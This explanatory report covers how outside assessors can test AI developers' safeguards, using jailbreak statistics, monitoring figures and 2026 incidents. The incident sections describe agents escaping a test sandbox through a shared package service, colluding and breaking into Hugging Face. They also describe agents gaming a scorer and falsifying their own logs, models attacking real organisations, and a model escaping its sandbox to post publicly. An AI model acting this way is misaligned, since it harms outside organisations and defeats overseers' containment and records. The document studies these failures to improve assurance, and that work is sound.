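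The bound for a run of failed attacks also applies to hours of searching. Testers who spend 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak can't rule out a discovery rate of one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 50 equally skilled people who each search for 20 hours would together have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one.

Anthropic later invited the public to attack its classifiers. A public trial can bring in ideas that selected testers wouldn't have had. But the developer can't easily tell how skilled the participants are, and someone who finds a good jailbreak may not report it.

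Anthropic has since replaced the system in the 2025 trial. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe its successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had people attack the new system, with support from HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who find security flaws. Government testers from the UK and US and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of it.

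Anthropic had used one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs, but some attacks looked harmless when inputs and outputs were checked separately. The new design therefore evaluates each answer in the context of the whole conversation. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), this roughly halved the rate at which testers discovered high-risk vulnerabilities, from 0.019 to 0.009. This is good evidence of an improvement, provided the testers were equally skilled and tried equally hard both times.

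To save money, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both now run a cheap screen on all traffic and send only suspicious cases to a more expensive classifier. An assessor should test the cheap screen with particular care, because any attack it misses never reaches the expensive classifier.

### Hours of expert time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much effort experts need to break the safeguards on several developers' models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies says the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

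Seven hours is still less than one working day for an expert. That much work would probably discourage a curious teenager and delay someone without the testers' experience, but a well-organised group could easily spend the time. The comparison also involves only two models. It shows that a developer can quickly make jailbreaks much harder to find, but not that models in general become 40 times as resistant every six months.

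A model's safeguards can be much stronger against some kinds of misuse than others. Davies reports that one jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. An assessor given only the first figure would badly overestimate the model's resistance to other requests, such as those for help with fraud. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

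More capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak, with capability explaining only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money each company has put into its defences. An assessor therefore can't assume that a developer's newest model has good safeguards just because it is more capable.

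Expert hours are probably the most useful of the four measures for judging whether safeguards would stop a determined attacker. But they are expensive to measure, and the result depends on who the experts are. A team that broke the previous model's safeguards last month will start with ideas that a new team would need days to develop. The figure also applies only to the first person to find a jailbreak, since others can use it within minutes if that person posts it online.

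### Detection and repair

Once attackers have a working jailbreak, the damage depends on how long they can use it. Suppose experts need seven hours to break one developer's safeguards, but the developer takes a month to notice. Experts can break a second developer's safeguards in one hour, but that developer closes the account and fixes the weakness within a day. A criminal with a long list of questions might well prefer the first developer, even though its safeguards take seven times as long to break.

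*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports figures for one monitoring layer at Anthropic. After each answer, the system prompts Claude for a short assessment of the conversation, including a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flag 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

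These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show what share of all misuse the system catches. If both miss the same cases, agreement will still be high. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified, which supports the new layer but also shows that the older methods had gaps.

A 1 percent false-positive rate can create a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations involve serious misuse. If the system catches 78 of those, it will also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations will involve serious misuse. Reviewers would depend heavily on the priority scores to find them.

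Using the same model for the conversation and the assessment is cheap, and Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as the models do. But sharing a model may weaken the layer against some attackers, because a model that a user has convinced that a harmful request is legitimate might make the same mistake when it assesses the conversation. Testers can check this by comparing how often the assessment catches successful attacks with how often it catches failed ones. The rate for successful attacks matters more, and the overall rate could hide it.

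Monitoring that takes place after a model has answered cannot prevent that answer. The relevant figures for an assessor are the time from the first harmful answer to the first human review, and the time from that review to a fix that withstands a new attack. A developer could measure both by having testers use a working jailbreak without telling the monitoring team.

### What the newest system cards add

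Developers publish many of their results in *system cards*, long documents that accompany new models. One of Anthropic's cards from early 2026 reports separate tests for harmful requests, harmless requests, harder versions of both, requests with ambiguous context, and conversations. This selection is sensible and covers much of what the company recommended in November.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, covers one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Those on Mythos are more permissive, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, so a safeguard result for one product can't be assumed to hold for the other. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi noted that some safeguard scores had fallen since earlier models, although most remained very high. He suspected that the model was often right and the grading rules wrong. He may be right, but a developer could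 use the same explanation to dismiss any bad result. Having human experts grade a sample of the disputed answers would settle the question.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the system cards for GPT-6.2 include tests of whether agents get round restrictions or exceed their permissions. These tests concern unauthorised actions by the models themselves, so good results wouldn't show that the models resist misuse by customers.

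A dramatic result can also come from a test that doesn't measure safeguards. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the versions AISI tested lacked the public versions' protections against cyberattacks. The test showed what the model could do for someone who got past those protections, which makes it more important to know how many hours getting past them would take.

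### How access changes the result

Outside testers can only measure what a developer gives them access to. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for tests of what a model can do, but the same differences in access also affect tests of safeguards.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
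|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read answers | Minimal | Minor updates, or models with low risk |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internals | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | See all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Very large advances, or release decisions that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access. In their reading, AL1, the lowest of the three levels, corresponds to the code's "best practice". A developer that gave testers only AL1 access could therefore truthfully say that it gave them best-practice access.

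An AL1 tester who fails to get a harmful answer may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. If the developer also supplies a version without trained refusals, or switches the filters off, the tester can measure what each layer contributes. Knowing how the filters work would help testers find weaknesses faster, but this information would also help attackers if it leaked.

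Test results also depend on how long the testers had. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. If a team finds no jailbreak in five days, the developer should report that this team found none in five days, rather than just "no jailbreak found".

The access given to testers can make a test harder or easier than a real attack. For example, a developer may exempt testers from account bans so that they can keep working. The hours they need to get past the safeguards then reflect the refusals and filters but not the account checks, which might have forced a real attacker to start again many times. Any figure for expert hours should come with a note of what the testers knew, which safeguards were switched on and whether the developer would have banned them.

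### When a result expires

The result of a safeguard test applies to one model with one set of filters at one time. Within days, the journalist who asked about protein got a normal answer to the same question. That was an improvement, but a looser filter may let through some harmful requests that the old one blocked. A developer that fixes false refusals should therefore repeat the attacks.

Changing a model's settings can affect how well it resists attacks as much as switching to a new model. In Cisco's tests, turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of attacks in conversation roughly in half, by more than 40 percentage points. A customer who used one setting but relied on the result for the other would have badly misjudged the model's resistance to these attacks.

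The software around a model can have a similar effect. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) submitted each of 50 requests three times to language models and to scientific research agents built on them. In several cases, attacks succeeded much more often against the agent than against the model alone, and the agent explicitly refused less often. A developer's test results may therefore not apply to a product that another company builds on its model.

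Attack methods also change, even when the developer changes nothing. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. AISI's earlier seven-hour figure measures the work of human experts, so it may greatly overstate the effort an attacker with a similar tool would need.

Tests of safeguards can become less informative over time. OpenAI notes that a new generation of models may easily recognise a test environment as artificial even if the previous generation did not. A developer can easily rerun a fixed set of requests after every update, and a sudden change in the score is a useful warning. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the safeguards still work, because the test repeats requests they have already handled, while attackers have had months to think of new ones.

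## Incidents at AI developers and the practices that were in place

An incident is an unplanned test of a company's safeguards. Like a successful attack exercise, it proves that a route past them existed on a certain date and shows how long the defenders took to notice. But nobody agreed on the rules beforehand, so outsiders can get hurt, and investigators have to reconstruct events from whatever records survive. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a company's own models got past its safeguards. The disclosures are detailed enough to compare the practices in place with what went wrong. Some of the practices lacked a clear written rule, some didn't cover every route, some weren't in regular operation, and some didn't work.

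### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack software, partly to decide what safeguards they need before release. To measure the models' full ability, it switches off some of those safeguards during the tests. It therefore relies on a *sandbox*, an environment closed off from the internet and the company's other systems, to contain the agents. In July 2026, agents in these tests escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face.

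OpenAI described its practices in a technical report on 26 August. Each run had its own isolated container with restricted outside connections. Agents got software packages from an internal service, so they did not need to contact public sites. OpenAI also had monitoring tools and on-call staff who investigated alerts. An assessor compiling a practice inventory could have truthfully recorded all of these.

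The weak point was the package service, which agents in separate sandboxes shared. They used it to exchange messages and eventually to reach the internet. OpenAI had several chances to notice:

- **26 May:** Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cyber test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
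- **5 July:** After the package service crashed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, two weeks after the June alert. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the intrusion, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were probably responsible.

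Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The alerts worked at least twice before the break-in, and staff investigated both times. The failure on 27 June was the decision to let the test continue. OpenAI is now writing down which signals staff must escalate and who can stop a test, which suggests that its earlier rules didn't clearly cover agents that break out of a test.

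One team saw the agents' message board in May, and responders came across it in June. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand that the board existed or why it mattered. An assessor who interviewed only those leaders would have received an honest but incorrect answer about it.

OpenAI's repair also failed. The rebuilt service blocked the first three attempts to reach outside addresses, but agents regained internet access less than 47 hours after the service came online. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, so the service would have passed a retest limited to those, but the agents found others.

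OpenAI also had a system that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had mainly used this system for internal coding work and hadn't applied it to these tests. According to OpenAI, the version it now runs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made this estimate after learning what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had stopped the test. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

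### Two accounts of the same attack

METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the same day, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

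OpenAI had supplied the transcripts, so the investigators checked whether any were missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Any assessor who depends on a company for records could use the same check if there is a second set of records to sample from.

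The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on several points. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) had given a similar explanation in July. METR found that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. The difference affects the remedy, since hiding the answers better won't stop agents that are trying to tamper with the scoring.

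The accounts also differ on how many tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, have never been solved by any model. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 percent can't be solved in the intended way. Both figures could be right, because an agent may get a correct answer in an unintended way. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for that.

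The most important difference for assessors concerns the records. METR found that agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of its transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That passage is mostly about training, so the two statements may concern different runs or different logs. Assessors normally use logs to check whether people operated a control as described, so if a model can edit the log, assessors need a second record that the model can't reach.

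METR's investigation doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of its own practices. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The seven questions the two agreed on didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. METR also hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of what happened after the alerts. Much of what OpenAI admits is unflattering, which makes the account more believable, but the company could still have left out something worse.

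The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found errors in the agents' work and couldn't rule out that the agents had deliberately deceived them. METR believes a full investigation should also trace the causes in training and examine whether the developer's remedies address them. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. METR and Redwood had six days on site, but the embedded assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November allow more time.

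### Anthropic's tests that were not offline

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

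An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic believed that they had no internet access and told the models so in its instructions. But the two companies had misunderstood each other, and the machines had a live connection that neither company knew about.

A questionnaire would have given false reassurance here, because both companies would have sincerely answered that the tests were offline. An interviewer might have exposed the misunderstanding by asking each company who was responsible for blocking internet access. The simplest and surest check would have been to try opening a public website from a test machine. Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the tests, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

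The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so some of the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic contrasts its proactive review with OpenAI's case. The company deserves some credit for finding incidents that no victim had reported, and it stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. But it started looking only after a competitor's failure became public.

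Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developer intends). Its reason is that the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they mostly took the real systems they found for part of the exercise. This explanation fits most of the evidence, but it fits less well with the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. The distinction matters little when assessing Anthropic's safeguards, because a sandbox should contain even a model that misbehaves.

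Outsiders have less to compare with Anthropic's account than with OpenAI's. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. METR did publish a report on Anthropic in November, but that report concerns how far AI speeds up the company's research and is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

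### A model that outlasted its tests

The third case, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), involved an internal model that can work on a problem by itself for very long periods. OpenAI had tested the model beforehand, but during limited internal use, staff saw it do things that the company's existing tests hadn't revealed. The case involved no break-in at another company.

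In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox and then posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but outsiders had already seen it and later used the method it described.

Repeating a short test doesn't make up for its length. If a model typically needs an hour to find a weakness, a test that stops after 20 minutes will probably miss it, even if the company runs the test 1,000 times. If every attempt failed, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be very low, but it would apply only to 20-minute attempts.

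The model also carried out sequences of actions that nobody would have approved as a whole, although each step looked acceptable. An assessor who tested the approval system only on single actions could have found no failures.

OpenAI's limited release worked as a further test, because staff were watching the model and could withdraw it. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. OpenAI then recreated some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

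This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI fixed much of what it found. But the company replayed only a small number of situations, and it notes that the model wouldn't necessarily misbehave the same way twice. Tests built from past failures are also likely to miss new kinds of failure.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention since it had restored access several weeks earlier. That same day, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The statement could still be true, since it covered one model's internal use and not the cyber tests, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it as an assessment of OpenAI's safeguards in general.

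### Which checks could have revealed the failures

The table covers six practices from the three cases. The columns marked "judgement" contain inferences from the published accounts, not findings by the companies or METR.

| Practice in place | Question it failed (judgement) | How the failure came to light | Earlier check that could have shown it (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: isolation of agents in cyber tests | Does it stop an attacker? | Internal alerts, then contact with Hugging Face | An exercise that starts inside the sandbox |
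| OpenAI: response to alerts | Does a written rule exist for stopping a test? | OpenAI's investigation after the break-in | An interview about who can stop a test and when, or a drill |
| OpenAI: monitoring of models' reasoning | Does it cover every route? | OpenAI's investigation after the break-in | A questionnaire that asks which work it covers |
| Anthropic: offline tests at a partner | Does it cover every route? | Review of old transcripts | A configuration check |
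| Anthropic: review of test transcripts | Do staff operate it each time? | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | An interview about who read the latest batch, then a check of a sample |
| OpenAI: tests before internal use of a long-running model | Does it stop misbehaviour in real use? | Limited, monitored use by staff | An exercise as long as real use; an interview could show that the tests were too short |

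Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, Anthropic's offline tests could also count as a failure of operation, because the companies intended to block internet access on those machines but did not.

If an assessor had asked only whether each practice existed, the correct answer would probably have been "yes" all six times. More specific questions could have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring and the lack of a clear rule for stopping tests. A configuration check could have shown that OpenAI's supposedly separate agents shared a service, but it wouldn't have revealed the unknown flaws in that service, which someone had to look for. Recording that OpenAI ran exercises wouldn't have been enough, because the company already had a red-team process for its security.

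The last column shows which kinds of check could have found each failure. It does not estimate how likely an assessor was to make those checks, because the right check is much easier to pick once the failure is known. In June 2026, an assessor at OpenAI would have had hundreds of systems to choose from and no particular reason to start with the one that delivered software packages.

### California's lawsuit

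On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

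AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

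Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

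Anthropic's incidents give some support to the first part of that reply, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI's own safeguards were inadequate. Bonta can point to the warnings in May, June and early July, which OpenAI itself disclosed, but the court would have to decide what the company should have understood at the time rather than what seems obvious now.

The lawsuit also alleges that the extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't been open enough. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, even OpenAI's internal count may be too low.

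### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

To calculate how often safeguards fail, an assessor needs the number of failures and the number of opportunities for failure. Published incidents don't reliably show either number.

The incident rate calculated from Anthropic's figures depends heavily on which transcripts were searched. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found incidents in six, or about one in 23,500. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident after scanning about 481 million transcripts, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports. That incident dated from January but was not found until August. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* puts the new total at seven runs, which works out at about one in 69 million transcripts. The apparent rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 although Anthropic had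 found more failures, presumably because the larger search included many transcripts in which the model had no chance of reaching the internet.

The number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part. But the agents were recruiting one another, so these were not 700 independent failures of the sandbox.

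A company can estimate how many incidents it has missed by having two teams search the same records separately. Suppose one team finds 12 incidents, the other finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it may have found half of all incidents, which would put the total at about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four would remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both teams use similar search terms and miss the same cases. It also can't account for activity that left no record.

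Comparing companies is even harder, because OpenAI's alleged 80 losses of control and Anthropic's four incidents use different definitions, and the companies may have run very different numbers of tests. Ranking developers by their published incidents would also favour those that never search their transcripts for incidents.

Incident reports also describe safeguards failing much more often than succeeding. Most attacks that a safeguard stops never appear in a report, so an assessor can't use the reports to work out what share of attacks it stops. Anthropic mentions one exception, in which a public software registry's security system removed a harmful package about an hour after one of Anthropic's models had uploaded it.

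## How to combine an inventory with tests at an AI developer

An accurate inventory of practices at OpenAI or Anthropic in early 2026 could still have missed the failures behind that summer's incidents, while testing every practice would have cost too much. An assessor can address both problems by using the inventory to choose what to test, then correcting the inventory based on the results.

### Seven steps

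1. The assessor and the company write down a *claim* and the attacker it concerns. Nobody can test "we protect our model weights". They can test "an engineer acting alone, or an outsider with one engineer's stolen account, can't copy the full weights of an unreleased model out of the company's systems".
2. The assessor uses the claim to draw up the *inventory*: every copy of those weights, every route by which this attacker could reach one, and the controls on each route.
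3. The assessor checks the inventory's *coverage* against a source that the security team didn't write, such as the bills for cloud storage, and finds out which routes each control misses.
4. On the routes that a control does cover, the assessor checks *records* to see whether staff operated it every time.
5. Outside testers *attack* the controls that carry the most weight, starting from any weak spots that the coverage check and the records revealed.
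6. The assessor *adds* any new route the testers found to the inventory, then looks for the same weakness elsewhere in the company.
7. The assessor writes a *conclusion* and the conditions under which it will expire.

The first four steps should usually take days or weeks, while an attack exercise can take months. Doing them first saves money, because testers might otherwise spend three weeks finding a forgotten server that someone could have found in an afternoon by checking last month's cloud bill.

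An assessor can find the most important controls by imagining each one removed in turn and asking whether an attacker could then succeed. Suppose a company has two-person approval and a strict cap on how much data can leave its network. If the cap alone would stop an engineer who got round the approval, testers should spend much of their time on the cap. If one research team is exempt from the cap, approval is the only protection there, so that team's systems are the best place for testers to try to get round it.

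Testers also need some time to look for their own way in without using the inventory, so that the exercise can find weaknesses the inventory misses.

An assessor can also draw a wrong conclusion about a whole company from accurate findings about one part of it, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls an *abstraction error*. For example, an auditor may examine the best-known product and overlook unreleased models, variants for particular customers, or weights in a customer's data centre. Or the auditor may find excellent protection around a public service and miss that the servers used for training are exposed. Both errors begin in the second step, so the assessor should build the inventory from the claim ("any unreleased model") rather than from the company's list of products.

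### Five developers that all answer yes

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a questionnaire includes the question "Must two people approve every copy of your model weights?" and five AI developers, A to E, all answer yes. A practice inventory would report that 100 percent of them have the practice. An assessor then checks the claim from the first step at each company.

| Developer | Storage locations under the rule | Copies with a valid approval, last six months | Six-week exercise with an engineer's account |
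|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 11 | Not yet checked | Not yet run |
| B | 8 of 8 | 42 of 48 | Not yet run |
| C | 12 of 12 | 35 of 35 | Testers copied a dummy weights file on day 11 |
| D | 10 of 10 | 51 of 51 | No copy; defenders noticed on day 4 |
| E | 7 of 7 | 20 of 20, from a log that administrators can edit | No copy; cloud provider out of scope |

At A, the cloud bills include two storage locations that the security team hadn't listed: an old backup and a server used by an outside testing partner. Neither enforces the rule, so an engineer acting alone could copy the weights from either one. This shows that the claim is false without the expense of an exercise. A should fix both locations before the assessor continues.

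B's rule requires a second approval everywhere, but six copies had none. On-call engineers made all six at night, when they used an emergency override to restore a failed server. They had a good reason, but a thief with an on-call account could use the same override. B could require a second on-call engineer to confirm each use. When the testers attack B, they should start with an on-call account.

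C's coverage and records are perfect. The testers phoned C's helpdesk, pretended to be the second approver, and claimed to have lost their phone. The helpdesk reset the password, and the testers approved their own request. The log lists two names and two approvals for this theft, so checking more records wouldn't have exposed it. C now has to add password resets to its inventory and find out which other approvals depend on them.

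Only company D's evidence supports the claim as written. That support is modest, because a single stopped attack is statistically compatible with defences that let through up to 95 percent of attacks. Its strength also depends on how good the testers were.

E would look as good as D in a one-line summary, even though E's administrators could have deleted the record of an unapproved copy from the log and the testers weren't allowed to touch the data centre where the weights are stored. The assessor therefore can't make the broader claim E wanted, and can say only that testers with an ordinary engineer's account failed to copy the weights through E's own systems in six weeks, which is still worth knowing.

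### What a yes and an exercise are worth

Bayes' rule shows how far each piece of evidence should change an assessor's mind. Suppose the assessor starts with a 50 percent probability that a developer's two-person approval works against the attacker in the claim. A developer whose control works answers yes 95 percent of the time. One whose control doesn't work still answers yes 80 percent of the time, because it has a policy and believes in it. After a yes, the probability is

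P(works | yes) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%

The answer has changed the assessor's estimate by only four percentage points. Since all five developers gave the same answer, it also hasn't helped the assessor tell them apart.

Suppose that a working control passes the exercise 90 percent of the time and a faulty one passes 30 percent of the time. A pass raises the probability that the control works from 54 to 78 percent, and a fail lowers it to 15 percent. The probability stays above zero after a fail because a good control can fail for reasons that matter less in practice, for example if the testers started with access that no real attacker could get. It would still be wrong for C to keep making its claim, because the testers did what the claim said nobody could do.

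The coverage and record checks also add evidence. Suppose clean results on both are 90 percent likely if the control works and 50 percent likely if it is faulty. The probability that D's control works then rises from 54 percent after D answers yes to 68 percent after the checks and 87 percent after the exercise. This assumes that the checks and the exercise fail for unrelated reasons, which may be too generous.

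The result also depends on the assessor's starting estimate. A sceptic who began at 20 percent would be at 23 percent after a yes and 47 percent after a yes and a pass. After a yes and a fail, the sceptic would be at 4 percent and the other assessor at 15 percent. People who disagree about a company's security should therefore expect to still disagree after one good exercise, but much less after a bad one.

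### Questionnaires and attacks in UK finance

UK financial regulators already collect evidence from both inventories and tests. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority created CQUEST, a multiple-choice questionnaire. Firms report, for example, whether their board has approved a cyber security strategy and how they detect and respond to incidents. The Investment Association, a trade body for investment managers, calls the answers a "valuable snapshot" of a firm's capability.

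General questions need some explanation when they are applied to unusual technology. The Bank of England's *Guidance for completing the Cyber Resilience Questionnaire (CQUEST)*, which is for firms trying out distributed ledgers (the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies), explains that "devices" could include any computer or drive that holds a replica of the ledger. An AI developer would need a similar note that "data" includes partly trained models. Without it, a security manager could honestly answer a question about data by describing only the customer database, and overlook the model weights.

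The regulators' attack exercises, called CBEST, began in 2014. According to the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a regulator can request a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one. The firm hires two accredited companies. One studies who might plausibly attack the firm and what those attackers could learn about it, then writes attack scenarios. The other carries out the scenarios on the firm's live systems.

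A small *control group* of senior people runs the test from inside the firm and can halt it if it threatens a real service. No other employees may know about it. If the control group suspects that anyone else has found out about the test, it must tell the regulator immediately. When another company runs important systems for the firm, someone from that company may need to join the control group. An AI developer that keeps its weights in a cloud provider's data centre could use the same arrangement to avoid E's problem.

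The guide suggests about six weeks for setting up the test, ten for studying the threats, 14 for the attack and four for closing. In practice, a test takes nine to 12 months on average. The regulator receives the reports, normally without redactions, and supervises the fixes.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 of these tests and counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as systems without security updates, passwords in spreadsheets, accounts with more access than their users needed, and poorly tuned alarms. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling, the same weakness that let testers into the invented developer C.

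Firms also rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and scored above target in all four areas. These scores may well be fair, because knowing about attackers is a different skill from keeping them out. But a regulator with only the self-assessments would have formed a much more favourable impression of the sector than one who also had the test results.

The tests keep finding the same kinds of weakness. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as writing that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences, which is disappointing after more than a decade of testing. The tests may still be useful, because the regulators may test different firms each year and attackers have also improved. A list of weaknesses also doesn't show whether tested firms later suffer fewer breaches.

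The regulators could learn more from the two programmes by comparing their results. If firms that claim to store passwords safely often turn out to keep them in spreadsheets, the regulators would know how little they can trust that answer from firms they haven't tested. A regulator of AI developers could use the same comparison to replace the invented 95 and 80 percent with real figures, although collecting enough cases from so few companies would take many years.

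### How much an audit takes on trust

The regulator who receives a CBEST report knows how the test was done, but most readers of an audit of an AI developer won't know how the audit was done. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, based on how much access the auditor had and how much the auditor relied on the company's own claims. The costs and dates in the table are estimates from January 2026, which they consider highly uncertain.

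| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
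| AAL-4 | Continuous | That nobody has an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that significant investment starts soon. When they wrote, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend that every developer of advanced AI have at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the companies with the most capable models move to AAL-2 soon.

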